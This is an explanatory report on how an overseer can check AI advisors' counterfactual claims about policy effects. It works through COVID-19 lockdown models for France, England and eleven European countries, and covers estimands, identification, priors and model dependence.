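# Checking AI claims about what an untried policy would have caused

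## What does a claim about an untried policy say, and why can no one check it directly?

A counterfactual claim states what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Such claims are common in politics, for example that an earlier lockdown would have saved thousands of lives or that a country would have grown faster outside a currency union. Economists, epidemiologists and historians have long made them, and AI systems now do too. In this report, an AI advisor is an AI system that makes counterfactual claims about policy, and the overseer is the person or body that must decide whether to rely on them.

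Some governments already want AI in this role. In June 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that an AI system would become an advisory member of its cabinet (The National, *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*, 2025). In September 2026 the cabinet approved a "Cabinet AI Advisor". According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, it consists of 32 specialised AI advisors that assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each matter before the cabinet and make recommendations. The office describes safeguards for confidentiality and cybersecurity, and an approved set of sources, but no test of whether the assessments are right. Such a test is hard to design because assessing a policy's impact means comparing a world that has the policy with a world that does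 not, and only one of the two ever happens.

### One answer, taken apart

France entered its second national COVID-19 lockdown in autumn 2020. Mao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*, used an AI system called GABLE to estimate what would have happened without it. They found that if France had kept its late-October measures, hospitals would have admitted 45.8% more patients over the following four weeks. A minister would probably take this to mean that the lockdown prevented a certain number of admissions or, after someone had multiplied by a fatality rate, a certain number of deaths.

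GABLE starts from diaries in which French people, before the pandemic, recorded everyone they met on an ordinary weekday. A large language model (GPT-4o mini, for this calculation) receives a diary, the rules in force and the state of the epidemic, and marks each contact as kept or dropped. The kept contacts are combined into a table of how often people in each age group meet people in the others. A conventional epidemic model uses that table to calculate infections and hospital admissions for the next week, the new admissions go back to the language model, and the cycle repeats. Mao and colleagues ran this once with the lockdown rules and once with the October rules. The run without a lockdown had 41.4% more contacts, which produced the 45.8% figure.

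Interventions here are measures against infection other than drugs or vaccines, such as closing schools and ordering people to stay at home. They work by lowering the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. Because each round of infection multiplies the last, a small disagreement about R leads to a large one about deaths. If R would have stayed at 1.1 without a policy, ten rounds of infection would have multiplied new cases by about 2.6; at 1.3, they would have multiplied them by nearly 14. To estimate how many deaths a lockdown prevented, an epidemic model has to assume or infer what R would have been without the lockdown, which nobody could observe.

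A claim's estimand is the exact quantity it refers to, defined by the policy, the alternative it is compared with, the population, the period and the outcome measured. For the French claim, these are the lockdown as France imposed it, the late-October measures left unchanged, the population of France, four weeks, and hospital admissions. Changing any one of them changes the number. A lockdown one week late is a different alternative from no lockdown, and GABLE gives it a smaller excess than a lockdown two weeks late. Deaths are a different measure from admissions, and converting admissions to deaths requires an assumption about how many of the extra patients would have died in hospitals that were admitting almost 50% more people.

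The estimate also depends on the baseline. The simulated run without a lockdown had 45.8% more admissions than the simulated run with one. But the simulated lockdown produced 9.7% fewer admissions than French hospitals recorded, so the run without a lockdown is only about 32% above the recorded count. Comparing two simulated runs is generally sounder because an error common to both partly cancels, but this assumes that both runs share the error.

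Sometimes the estimand, the quantity to be estimated, has to change. *When effects cannot be estimated* (2021) examines how much the rate of overdose deaths changes because of US laws that let people who use opioids, their relatives and bystanders obtain naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. Because the effects of these laws are difficult to estimate, the paper redefines the estimand. An overseer should want to know when an AI advisor has done the same, because the advisor's answer may be good but address a different question from the one the government asked.

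### Two outcomes, one of them seen

Economists and statisticians express the problem using potential outcomes. For France in those four weeks, let Y(1) be the number of admissions with the lockdown and Y(0) the number without it. The effect of the lockdown is Y(1) − Y(0), where both terms are for the same country in the same weeks and only the policy differs. In *Econometric Causality*, Heckman (2008) defines potential outcomes for any "agent", such as a patient, a firm or a country, and for any number of alternative policies, each with its own outcome.

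France locked down, so its hospital records contain Y(1), the outcome with a lockdown. Better record-keeping would not add Y(0), the outcome without one. A claim about Y(0) therefore lacks a ground truth, an actual answer to score it against.

In a simulation, however, a researcher can run the same epidemic twice. In *EpiWorld*, Memon, Su and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that proposes interventions and tests them in a model fitted to epidemic data. When the data came from a simulator, they could run each proposed policy in that simulator to see its effect. They also applied the system to real records from US states. The fitted model estimated 59.3% fewer hospitalisations over eight weeks of the Omicron wave under the proposed policies than under the policies the states actually followed. As they note, no simulator generated those records, so that figure can't be checked in the same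 way.

Forecasts are easier to check because people can eventually compare them with what happened. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, phrases the counterfactual question as one about the past: "What if I had done ... ?" Waiting does not help anyone check an answer to that question. Mao and colleagues did run a holdout test, in which a researcher fits a model on some of the data and scores its predictions on the rest. They withheld the later admissions and scored GABLE's projections for the policies that France actually adopted. Over 13 starting weeks, the average error was 2.8% one week ahead and 21.7% four weeks ahead. This is useful evidence about the system, but they state that it "does not establish the accuracy of any individual counterfactual effect".

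In a separate exercise, they hid future policy changes from GABLE, so it forecast admissions as if the current rules would continue. Its largest errors were in the forecasts from the weeks beginning 12 and 26 October, just before the lockdown took hold, which were far too high. Because these forecasts assumed no lockdown, they were also claims about Y(0), and those claims may have been accurate. If so, the gap between the forecasts and the recorded admissions is the effect of the lockdown. But the gap may be partly effect and partly error, and no one can separate the two using the admissions record alone.

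In the early 1990s, Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who ran large forecasting tournaments, asked experts whether the Soviet Union would still have existed in that decade if Ronald Reagan had never been president. Conservatives tended to think so and liberals tended not to. Tetlock recalls in *Counterfactual History* (2015) that the answers followed ideology so closely that the question could have served as an item on an ideology scale. The experts agreed that history could easily have gone on without Reagan, who nearly died in an assassination attempt in 1981, but they disagreed about what would have come next, and nobody could prove them wrong. Tetlock compared this to running experiments in which "you always get to invent the data in the control group".

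Tetlock saw a partial solution. Suppose that before the invasion of Iraq, some forecasters had predicted what would follow both with and without an invasion. One could then trust those who did well on what followed the invasion about what would have happened without it. He thought this was not meaningless. In the same discussion, the political scientist Robert Axelrod replied that it depends on whether both predictions draw on the same knowledge, since someone can be right about Washington but wrong about Baghdad.

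GABLE should be judged by Axelrod's condition. Its good record under the real policies shows some skill at predicting how people behaved under those policies. It is less clear whether that skill carries over to how French people would have behaved in November without a lockdown. With hospital wards filling up, they might have stayed at home anyway.

### What the data settle without assumptions

Heckman separates three tasks. The first is defining the alternative. The second is identification, which means establishing whether the data and the stated assumptions would determine the answer even if the data were unlimited. The third is estimation, which means calculating the answer from the finite data at hand. He blames part of the controversy over causal claims on analysts who confuse these tasks. More data can reduce estimation error but can't solve an identification problem, so an estimate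 can have a narrow error bar even when the data don't identify the answer.

The economist Charles Manski developed a way to see how much identification the data provide before anyone assumes anything. Suppose 40% of regions adopted a policy, and 30% of those regions had some bad outcome, such as an overwhelmed hospital. What share of all regions would have had it if every region had adopted? As *Partial Identification*, a tutorial on these bounds, sets out, the answer has a part that we see and a part that we do not:

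share under universal adoption = 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × u

Here u is the share of the non-adopting regions that would have had the outcome if they had adopted. Nobody observed u, so it could be anything from 0 to 1, and the total could be anything from 12% to 72%. The range is 60 points wide because 60% of the regions never tried the policy. If no region had adopted it, the first term would be zero and the range would run from 0% to 100%. When every region adopts a policy, as in a nationwide lockdown, the share that would have had the outcome without it could also be anything from 0% to 100%.

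The effect of a policy is even more uncertain, because we also don't know what would have happened in the adopting regions without it. Suppose half of the non-adopting regions had the outcome. If no region had adopted, the total share would lie between 30% and 70%, depending on how the adopters would have fared. Subtracting this range from the range for universal adoption puts the effect anywhere from 58 percentage points fewer to 42 more. For a yes-or-no outcome, this interval is always 100 points wide, however many regions there are and however many adopted. It also always includes zero, so without assumptions, such data cannot show even whether the policy helps or harms.

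| Assumption added | Share with the outcome if all regions adopt | Effect compared with no region adopting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% to 72% | −58 to +42 points |
| The policy never causes the outcome in any region | 12% to 42% | −58 to 0 points |
| Adopters and non-adopters would fare alike under the same policy | 30% | −20 points |

Every row uses the same regions and outcomes, so the range narrows only because the analyst assumes more. The row with a single number rests on the strongest assumption, which fails if, for example, the regions that adopted the policy had better hospitals than the others. Manski, in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty*, calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility: the more an analyst assumes, the less believable the conclusion becomes. He does not conclude that analysts should assume nothing, but an AI advisor that reports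 "20 points fewer" has made such an assumption, and the overseer needs to find out what it was.

### How far the policy lies from anything on record

Which assumptions a claim needs depends on where, if anywhere, someone has tried the policy.

If another country tried the policy, its record can stand in for the missing outcome, provided the two countries would have fared alike under the same rules. If the same country tried the policy in an earlier year or in a milder form, the comparison avoids differences between countries, but the virus, the population's immunity and the public's patience may all have changed, and someone has to assume how the effect grows with the strength of the measure. Heckman treats both cases as the same problem of applying an effect estimated in one environment to another.

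Results from Memon and colleagues suggest that applying lessons to a different time can do more damage than applying them to a different place. Their system stores short lessons from earlier simulated epidemics. Applying lessons from California and New York to other states in the same phase of the epidemic cut hospitalisations by a further 9.0%, but outcomes were 12.1% worse when lessons from the Omicron wave were applied to a first wave in a population without immunity. Extra restrictions had little effect under Omicron, so the lessons from that wave led the system to respond too weakly. These results come from simulators and one system, but it is easy to imagine a real ministry making the same mistake.

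When nobody has tried a policy anywhere, the advisor has to build the answer from parts, such as how people respond to rules and how infections change with contacts. Heckman calls this kind of forecasting "a fundamental problem in knowledge" that policy analysts nevertheless have to solve daily. He advises modeling the mechanism explicitly, because the measured effect of one package of measures does not carry over to a different package without further assumptions. Memon and colleagues accept the same limit for their own system, which has to extrapolate when it makes claims about combinations of measures absent from the historical data.

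### Judgement and analysis

An AI advisor can arrive at a claim in two ways, and they leave the overseer with different things to inspect.

A language model can judge a policy's effect from what it has learned. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tests models this way. Each prompt names a policy, a country and a year, and the model must state whether an outcome would have gone up, gone down or not changed significantly if the policy had never been introduced. Some versions of the prompt have the model list causal channels and rival explanations first. Because the prompts supply no dataset, the overseer gets a direction and perhaps some reasons, but no calculation to repeat.

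The advisor can instead analyse data. *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026) describes Project APE, an automated system that does this to write policy evaluations. The overseer can ask for the specification, which is one complete set of choices about variables, sample, controls, model and method of inference. Someone else can then rerun the analysis, or change one choice and see whether the answer changes.

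GABLE mixes the two. The epidemic model is fitted to French hospital data, but the epidemic's history, the fitted parameters and the random seeds are identical in the runs with and without a lockdown. The whole difference of 45.8% therefore stems from the language model's judgements about which contacts people would have kept. What the language model read about the French epidemic in training may have influenced these judgements. Mao and colleagues hid the dates and the name of the disease and found that revealing them changed little, though they acknowledge that this does not rule out an influence.

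A different language model might have given different verdicts. Model dependence is the degree to which an answer changes when one defensible model replaces another. Mao and colleagues reconstructed the second lockdown with three language models, which produced averages of 3.98 to 5.83 daily contacts per person, compared with 12.67 before the pandemic. A fitted correction removes much of a difference in overall level but not a difference in how sharply people react to a change in the rules, and the claim about the lockdown depends on that reaction. GPT-4o mini was a reasonable choice because, of the three, it most closely tracked contact estimates from mobility data. But to limit the number of queries, Mao and colleagues ran the counterfactual scenarios only with that model, so how much the 45.8% would change under the other two is unknown.

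## Which alternative history is being compared? The 23,000 deaths in England

Mao and colleagues stated which rules applied in each of their two French simulations. The best-known claim about England's first lockdown also came from a model, but the public did not learn which rules it assumed until 2026, more than four years after the model appeared.

The claim comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry chaired by Baroness Hallett, which published its Module 2 report on political decision-making in November 2025. According to the report's Executive Summary, if the government had imposed a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March 2020, a week earlier than it did, England would have had 48% fewer deaths, or about 23,000 fewer, in the first wave up to 1 July.

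The Executive Summary introduces the figure with "modelling has established". The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* uses "Modelling shows", and Hallett's statement on the Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* uses the more careful "the evidence suggests". BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* omits the modelling and gives the report's finding as a week's delay having "led to 23,000 more deaths".

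The government introduced England's measures in steps. On 12 March it told people with a fever or a persistent dry cough to isolate themselves. On 16 March it advised social distancing and household quarantine, which were voluntary. On 18 March it announced that schools would close from the 23rd, and on the 23rd it ordered the lockdown. Anyone who imagines a lockdown one week earlier therefore has to decide what happens to the other measures.

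### Where the figure came from

The number goes back to a model in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) and to evidence that Neil Ferguson, an Imperial College London epidemiologist and co-author of the paper, gave to the Inquiry.

Knock and colleagues ran a separate epidemic model for each of England's seven health service regions. The model sorts people by age and stage of infection, and follows care homes and hospital patients separately. The rate at which the virus spreads follows a straight line between the dates of key policy changes, when its slope can change. They then searched for the parameter values that best reproduced the data on daily deaths, hospital admissions, occupied beds, test results and antibody surveys. In the fitted model, R was 2.8 at the start of the epidemic and 0.68 in mid-April,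 halfway through the lockdown.

To produce the alternative histories, the researchers kept the fitted values, changed the timing of the lockdown and simulated the epidemic again. Locking down a week earlier reduced estimated deaths up to 1 July from 48,600 to 25,600, a difference of 23,000. Estimated deaths rose to 132,800 when the lockdown came a week later.

The estimate of 25,600 deaths has a 95% credible interval of 15,900 to 38,400, meaning that, under the model, there is a 95% probability that the number lies in that range. Compared with 48,600 deaths, that is about 10,000 to 33,000 fewer. Even this range assumes that the model's structure is correct, including the straight lines that bend on policy dates.

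The Inquiry also muddles the period slightly, by attaching Ferguson's percentage to a different one. Ferguson (2023), in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, also gives a reduction of 48%, but for deaths up to the end of November 2020. Knock and colleagues' first-wave totals work out at a 47% reduction. The one-point difference matters little, but the period is part of the estimand.

### The voluntary measures moved as well

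In February 2026 Humpherson, the head of the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, wrote to the Inquiry about the claim. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (Humpherson, 2026), he objected that "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated confidence in the 48% and could mislead the public. He did not question the Inquiry's conclusions about timing.

He also reported that the modelled scenario brought both the mandatory lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March forward by a week, which Ferguson confirmed when the regulator checked with him. The Executive Summary did not mention this and presented the 23,000 as the effect of bringing the mandatory lockdown forward by a week.

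Checking the sources would not have helped much. Humpherson acknowledged that the paper did not explicitly set out this scenario. Ferguson's witness statement describes it as "moving the lockdown of 23rd March back to 16th March" and does not mention moving anything else.

The Inquiry's secretary replied the same day, accepting that "established" was "too definitive" (Connah, 2026). Connah pointed out the softer wording in the main report, where it is "estimated" that an earlier lockdown "could have" led to 23,000 fewer deaths. The Inquiry had since introduced stronger checks on statistics in its summaries. But it kept its finding that the lockdown should have come a week earlier and that this would have saved many thousands of lives. Connah wrote that Hallett had based that finding on all the written and oral evidence and had used the model to illustrate it.

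Connah replied that the paper had not made the role of the voluntary measures clear, and that Ferguson's confirmation "does not change the position". The main report had already explained that such modelling is uncertain and rests on assumptions.

This is a reasonable defence of the finding on timing, which rests on many witnesses and could still hold if one number were flawed. It is a weak answer about the voluntary measures, because softer wording can correct overstated certainty but can't fix a number attached to the wrong policy. If 23,000 is the effect of doing everything a week earlier, it could be an excellent estimate and still be of little use for judging the effect of an earlier lockdown.

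The distinction matters for the Inquiry's own argument, because the Inquiry also suggests in its "In Brief" summary that if the advisory restrictions had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary. A minister choosing between advice and compulsion would want to know how many of the 23,000 deaths each would have prevented, but a scenario that introduces both earlier cannot separate their effects.

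Two Oxford academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, attacked the claim more broadly on their blog. They argued that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled historical fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. The regulator's criticism of the word "established" supports their complaint about presentation. Whether the modelling is sound is a separate question that depends on how fast the virus was spreading in March 2020.

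### What a week is worth

Some simple arithmetic shows why the speed of spread matters so much. Suppose infections double every d days until a measure begins. If it begins seven days earlier, it begins with fewer infections, and if the epidemic then follows the same course as before, all later infections shrink in the same proportion:

later infections if the measure starts a week earlier = later infections in the actual history ÷ 2^(7/d)

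The table is an illustration and does not estimate what happened in England.

| Doubling time (d) | Later infections shrink by a factor of | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5.0 | 80% |
| 4 days | 3.4 | 70% |
| 7 days | 2.0 | 50% |
| 14 days | 1.4 | 29% |
| No growth | 1.0 | 0% |

So the value of acting a week earlier depends on how much spread had already slowed in the week the alternative history removes. That week depends on which measures the alternative history moves earlier.

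Moving only the lockdown, from 23 to 16 March, removes the growth between those dates, when people already had advice to keep their distance. Moving the voluntary measures too, from 16 to 9 March, shifts the whole sequence a week earlier. This removes a week of growth from before the advice, when the virus was presumably spreading faster.

Suppose infections doubled every four days before the voluntary measures and every seven days after them. Moving all the measures a week earlier would then prevent 70% of later infections, while moving only the lockdown would prevent 50%. The lockdown starts on 16 March in both cases, so "lockdown a week earlier" could describe either.

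In a second statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Ferguson put the actual doubling time in mid-March at 3.7 to 4.2 days. By the formula, moving everything a week earlier should have prevented about 70% of deaths. But the model gave 47%, which corresponds to a doubling time of about seven and a half days.

Ferguson attributes the smaller reduction to the autumn wave, which would have grown slightly faster after a milder spring. That faster growth could affect a total that runs to the end of November, but it can't explain why the reduction was already 47% on 1 July.

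Care homes may be part of the answer. Knock and colleagues estimated that 28% of deaths occurred there, and in their model, transmission inside care homes kept rising during the lockdown even as it fell outside. If deaths in care homes had not fallen at all and other deaths had fallen by 70%, the total would have fallen by about 50%. That is an extreme assumption, and someone would have to rerun the model to find out whether care homes are the reason. An overseer can use a rough calculation like this to work out what to ask the modellers.

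### Were infections already falling?

The table's last row matters because Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, argues that infections had stopped growing before the lockdown began.

Case counts could not show this either way in March 2020, because the number of tests and the rules about who got one were changing from week to week. Wood (2020), in *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, worked backwards from deaths instead, which hospitals and registrars recorded much more consistently. The deaths on a given day come from infections on many earlier days:

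expected deaths on day i = sum over d of (fatal infections on day i − d) × (share of fatal infections that lead to death after d days)

Other studies had estimated how long fatal infections last. In the distribution that Wood later adopted, half of the people who die do so within about 23 days of infection. From these durations and the known deaths, Wood could infer when the fatal infections began. Many infection curves fit the same deaths, including implausible ones that jump up and down from day to day, so his method favours smooth curves. Wood found that fatal infections in the UK were already declining before the full lockdown, which he dates to 24 March. In Sweden, which never had a full lockdown, they began to decline only a day or two later.

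The usual argument for lockdowns is that in country after country, cases and deaths rose before the government locked down and fell afterwards. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024), a later paper by Wood and colleagues, explains why this pattern is weak evidence. Governments lock down as a last resort, so cases are nearly always still rising when they do. Cases and deaths also lag infections by a week or more, so they would keep rising for a while even if earlier measures had already worked. And every wave ends eventually. The same pattern would therefore appear whether or not the lockdown caused the fall.

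The same paper compares Wood's curve with REACT-2, a survey that tested a random sample of people in England for antibodies and asked those who tested positive when their symptoms had started. Infections inferred from their answers also peaked before the lockdown, slightly earlier than in Wood's reconstruction. This is fairly good support because the survey does not use deaths. But it relies on people's memories, and some respondents probably mistook another winter illness for COVID-19. Wood and colleagues accept this but argue that there were too few such cases to account for the whole fall before the lockdown.

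Wood's preference for smooth curves could also put the peak in infections too early. If infections really climbed until 23 March and then dropped sharply, a smooth curve would round off that sudden turn. Wood examines this possible bias in the original paper.

Knock and colleagues concluded the opposite, that only national lockdowns consistently brought R below 1. In slides for a talk, Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025) attribute this conclusion to the Imperial model's use of straight lines to represent changes in spread. They report that when they let R follow a flexible curve and corrected what they regard as errors in the fitting, their estimates showed infections peaking before the lockdown, with R already below 1. Wood had found the same when he relaxed the assumptions behind the Europe-wide estimate by Flaxman and colleagues.

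Ferguson's evidence, however, counts against an early peak in infections. English hospitals reported 2,836 newly diagnosed patients in the week of 16 to 22 March and 9,117 in the following week, a doubling time of 4.2 days. Since admission came about nine days after infection on average, most of these people caught the virus between roughly 7 and 20 March. Infections were therefore still growing quickly around the middle of the month, though they could have peaked in the last few days before the lockdown. Ferguson also recalls that at the end of March his team overestimated the effect of the measures of 16 March and so predicted too early a peak.

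The two sides disagree less about whether the lockdown was necessary than the public argument suggests. Wood and colleagues call it uncontroversial that lockdowns suppress transmission, but they doubt that infections needed one to start falling. Ferguson writes that "we will never know" whether a more voluntary approach might have been enough in the UK. He notes that Swedes reduced their contacts almost as much as Danes, who were under mandatory rules, but that Sweden took longer to bring R below 1. He argues that, with or without mandatory rules, people would have had to cut their contacts about as much as they actually did.

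If Wood is right, that weakens the Inquiry's description of the 23,000 deaths much more than it weakens the scenario that Ferguson's team modelled. Moving only the lockdown a week earlier would have avoided a week in which growth was already slowing and then reversing. It could still have saved lives by making infections fall faster, but there would have been much less growth to prevent. Starting every measure a week earlier would have avoided a week of rapid growth, which is consistent with Wood's account. Someone could therefore accept that starting every measure a week earlier would have roughly halved deaths, but deny that an earlier lockdown order alone would have done so.

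### What to ask an AI advisor

The paper, the witness statement and the official summary all described a change in the date of the lockdown, and the voluntary measures became known only because a regulator asked. An overseer should therefore ask an AI advisor for the full estimand before discussing how accurate the number is. The advisor could give it as two dated lists side by side, one of what happened and one of what happens in the alternative history.

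For England, the lists would include the isolation advice of 12 March, the voluntary measures, the school closures, and the lockdown with its end date. If the lockdown starts a week earlier and still ends on 11 May, it lasts a week longer, and some of the lives saved may come from the extra week. The lists would also include later policy, because Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the government also brought forward its autumn restrictions.

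An alternative history can differ in things that nobody decides, such as how cautious people are and their risk of dying. People may have stayed at home in March because of official advice or because of the news from Italian and British hospitals. If it was the news, giving the advice a week earlier would not have made them just as cautious a week earlier. Knock and colleagues think the risk of dying fell during the first wave partly because hospitals became less crowded. With half as many patients, hospitals might never have been as crowded. For both caution and the risk of dying, the advisor should state whether it holds them fixed, changes them by assumption or calculates them.

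An advisor that runs a model can also change the date of the lockdown alone, the voluntary measures alone, and then both. The overseer should get the settings for each run along with the results, because a written description can leave out a measure that the settings include. An advisor that answers from what it has learned has no settings to share. If asked about an earlier lockdown in England, it may well repeat the 23,000 figure, since the Inquiry and the press repeatedly attributed that number to the wrong policy.

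## Can the data separate the policy's effect from everything else?

An advisor can state its estimand in full and still lack the data to estimate it. In March 2020, European governments closed schools, banned events and ordered lockdowns within days of each other, while people were becoming more cautious on their own. Infections then fell. Anyone who wants to attribute the fall to one of these changes has to separate its effect from those of the others, which is a problem of identification.

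In the best-known attempt, *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020) estimated that interventions in 11 countries had prevented 3.1 million deaths by 4 May 2020 (95% credible interval 2.8 to 3.5 million). They also estimated that lockdowns cut R by 81%, but said they could not identify the separate effects of the other measures. Dividing the reduction in R differently among the measures would change the 81%, whereas the estimate of deaths prevented depends on what R would have been without any measures.

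### From deaths back to policies

Flaxman and his colleagues, most of them at Imperial College London, worked from deaths because tests missed most infections. They published their equations in April 2020 in *Estimating the number of infections and the impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions*. The first equation links deaths to earlier infections in the same way as Wood's, with a fatality rate added. Wood let infections follow any smooth curve, but in the Imperial model they follow from R:

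infections on day t = R on day t × sum over earlier days s of (infections on day s) × (share of onward infections that happen after t − s days)

The model also reduces new infections as people become immune, but few people were immune that spring. The third equation brings in policy:

R on day t = starting R × exp(−(sum of the effects of the measures in force on day t))

An effect of 0 leaves R unchanged, an effect of 0.69 halves it, and an effect of 1.66 cuts it by 81%. On this log scale, the combined effect of several measures is the sum of their individual effects.

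The model has five measures: school closure, self-isolation of people with symptoms, encouragement of social distancing, a ban on public events, and lockdown. A sixth effect applies from the day of a country's first measure, whichever it was. Each country has its own starting R, but a measure has the same effect everywhere, except that the last measure each country introduced can be stronger or weaker there than elsewhere. R changes only on the day a measure begins, with no delay or gradual change.

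The researchers then looked for the starting values and effects that best reproduced the recorded deaths. They found that R fell from an average of 3.8 to 0.66.

### Two measures, one fall in R

Suppose a country bans public events and orders a lockdown a day or two later, and R falls from 3.8 to 0.8. The two effects have to add up to ln(3.8 ÷ 0.8), or about 1.56. Many pairs of numbers add up to that, and the table shows two.

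| | Lockdown does nearly everything | Equal effects |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the events ban | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| Effect of the lockdown | 1.50 | 0.78 |
| R with neither measure | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| R with both | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| R with the events ban only | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| R with the lockdown only | 0.85 | 1.7 |

In the actual history, R differs between the columns only during the day or two when the ban was in force alone. If the effects are equal, fewer people catch the virus in those days and fewer die later. But the model also estimates the starting R, and a slightly higher value would offset most of that reduction.

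Using deaths makes the gap even harder to detect. Flaxman and colleagues assumed an average of 5.1 days from infection to symptoms and 17.8 days from symptoms to death, with a standard deviation of about nine days for the total delay. People infected on the same day therefore die over several weeks, alongside people infected well before and after them. If both measures began on the same day, the two columns would fit that country's deaths equally well, however complete the records were.

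The two columns predict very different outcomes for a government that had used only one of the measures. If it had banned events but not locked down, new cases would have multiplied over three rounds of infection by about 46 in the first column and about 5 in the second. If it had locked down but not banned events, the epidemic would have shrunk in the first column and grown in the second. An AI advisor could report either version and show a close fit to the data. A holdout test would do little to distinguish them, because they predict nearly the same deaths while both measures stay in force.

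Data from more countries can help if those countries introduced the measures in a different order or further apart. A country that banned events three weeks before locking down would show fairly clearly what R was under the ban alone. The analyst then has to assume that a ban has the same effect in that country as in the others.

The 11 countries offered little variety of this kind. Gustafsson, Jaldén and colleagues (2020) point out in *Identifiability issues in estimating the impact of interventions on Covid-19 spread* that all the measures began within 22 days, most of them in a single week. They rewrote the Imperial model as a linear regression and calculated the best precision that any unbiased method could achieve with these dates. The lowest possible variance was 6 to 20 times smaller for the sum of the effects than for the individual effects. With real dates, as in the table, the total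 of 1.56 is much easier to estimate than its division into parts.

They also found that the condition number, which measures how strongly small changes in the data can alter the estimates, was above 1,000 for the published model. For this calculation, they assumed that infections could first be reconstructed from deaths, a step that adds its own errors.

### What fills the gap

A Bayesian analysis produces an answer even when the data fit two answers equally well. The analyst begins with a prior, a probability distribution chosen for each unknown quantity before seeing the data, and then updates it with the data. *Frequentist Inference for Semi-mechanistic Epidemic Models with Interventions* (Bong, Ventura and Wasserman, 2023) shows that this family of epidemic models, in its general form, has more unknowns than data points. Analysts can still calculate an answer, but the prior drives it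 "even with an infinite sample size", and the user sees no sign of the problem.

Flaxman and colleagues wanted a neutral prior, so they chose one that makes nearly every total reduction in R about equally likely before the data come in. But the prior also affects how that total is divided among the six effects. In a June 2020 blog post, Nic Lewis, who had criticised similar methods in climate science, compared two ways of reaching the total that the model had estimated. The prior density was about 28,000 times higher when one effect accounted for almost all of the reduction than when all six effects were equal.

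The prior does favour a single dominant measure, but less than that ratio suggests, because combinations with five effects near zero take up only a tiny part of the possible range. When Lewis replaced it with a nearly flat prior, the estimated effects of the other measures rose markedly from almost nothing. Lockdown still had by far the largest estimated effect, so the prior can't be the reason it ranked first.

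Lewis thought the reason was timing, because lockdown was the measure whose date best matched the turn in deaths under the assumed delay from infection to death. The estimate of the time from symptoms to death came from 24 patients in mainland China, and a peer reviewer had said it looked short for Europe. Lewis added three days to the delay and corrected one date each for Spain and Sweden. School closure's estimated effect was then slightly larger than lockdown's, and it was much larger with five extra days instead of three.

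A longer delay between infection and death means that the people who died caught the virus earlier, so the estimated fall in R moves back towards the earlier measures. Lewis pointed out that the model has information only about when a measure began, not about what it does. He did not claim that closing schools was the most effective measure. An error of three days in a delay of more than three weeks was enough to change which policy looked best, and a minister could not have learned this from the credible interval of 75% to 87% for lockdown.

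### The Swedish exception

Sweden was the only one of the 11 countries without a lockdown, and its deaths also rose and then fell. If every measure had the same effect everywhere, one of Sweden's milder measures would have to be powerful in the other ten countries too. The extra parameter for each country's last measure lets the model assign a large effect to that measure in Sweden without assigning the same effect elsewhere.

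Soltesz, Gustafsson and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of interventions on COVID-19*, ran the original code to see what this parameter did. With the extra parameter, the model estimated that banning public events, Sweden's last measure, cut R by 71% in Sweden but by less than 2% on average in the other ten countries. They thought it unlikely that lockdowns worked in just the ten countries that ordered them, while banning events worked nearly as well only in the one country that didn't. They suggested instead that the model assigns most of the fall in R to whichever measure came last.

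To test this, they changed which Swedish measure counted as the last. Sweden banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March and of more than 50 on 29 March, and either date could count as the start of the ban. Its high schools and universities moved online while younger children stayed in school, which may or may not count as school closure. Flaxman's team had used different definitions in different versions of the code. Depending on the definitions, Sweden's last measure was the events ban, school closure or the encouragement of distancing. Each time, the model attributed most of Sweden's fall in R to the last measure.

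This shows that the Swedish result is an artefact of the definitions. It is less informative about the other ten countries, because in Sweden only the last measure could have a large estimated effect. The data from the other countries had already held the effects of the milder measures, which were shared across countries, near zero.

Removing the extra parameter is more revealing. In *Sensitivity analysis of the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, an earlier version of the critique, Soltesz and his colleagues found that removing it raised the estimated effect of banning events in all 11 countries. They also ran the model on the United Kingdom and Sweden alone, and it attributed almost all of the effect to the ban in both countries and almost none to lockdown. In the model's data, the UK's ban and lockdown began on the same day, so British deaths could not be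 used to separate their effects, and the split between them depended on Sweden's deaths.

In a published reply, Flaxman and five co-authors conceded that the model needs a large extra effect to explain Sweden and that they could have stated this more explicitly. They agreed that a single country's deaths are not enough to separate the effects of the measures. When they analysed each country separately, the estimated effects of lockdown and the events ban had a correlation of −0.59, so when one was large, the other tended to be small. In Italy, no measure stood out.

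But they had wanted to know what worked in most countries, and they argued that such a finding should not depend on any one of them. Without the extra parameter, the model's estimates changed markedly depending on whether Sweden was included. The published model gave similar results whichever country they left out. So did a more flexible model that they now recommend, which lets each measure's effect vary somewhat from country to country. Even without the extra parameter, the probability that lockdown was the most effective measure was 76%.

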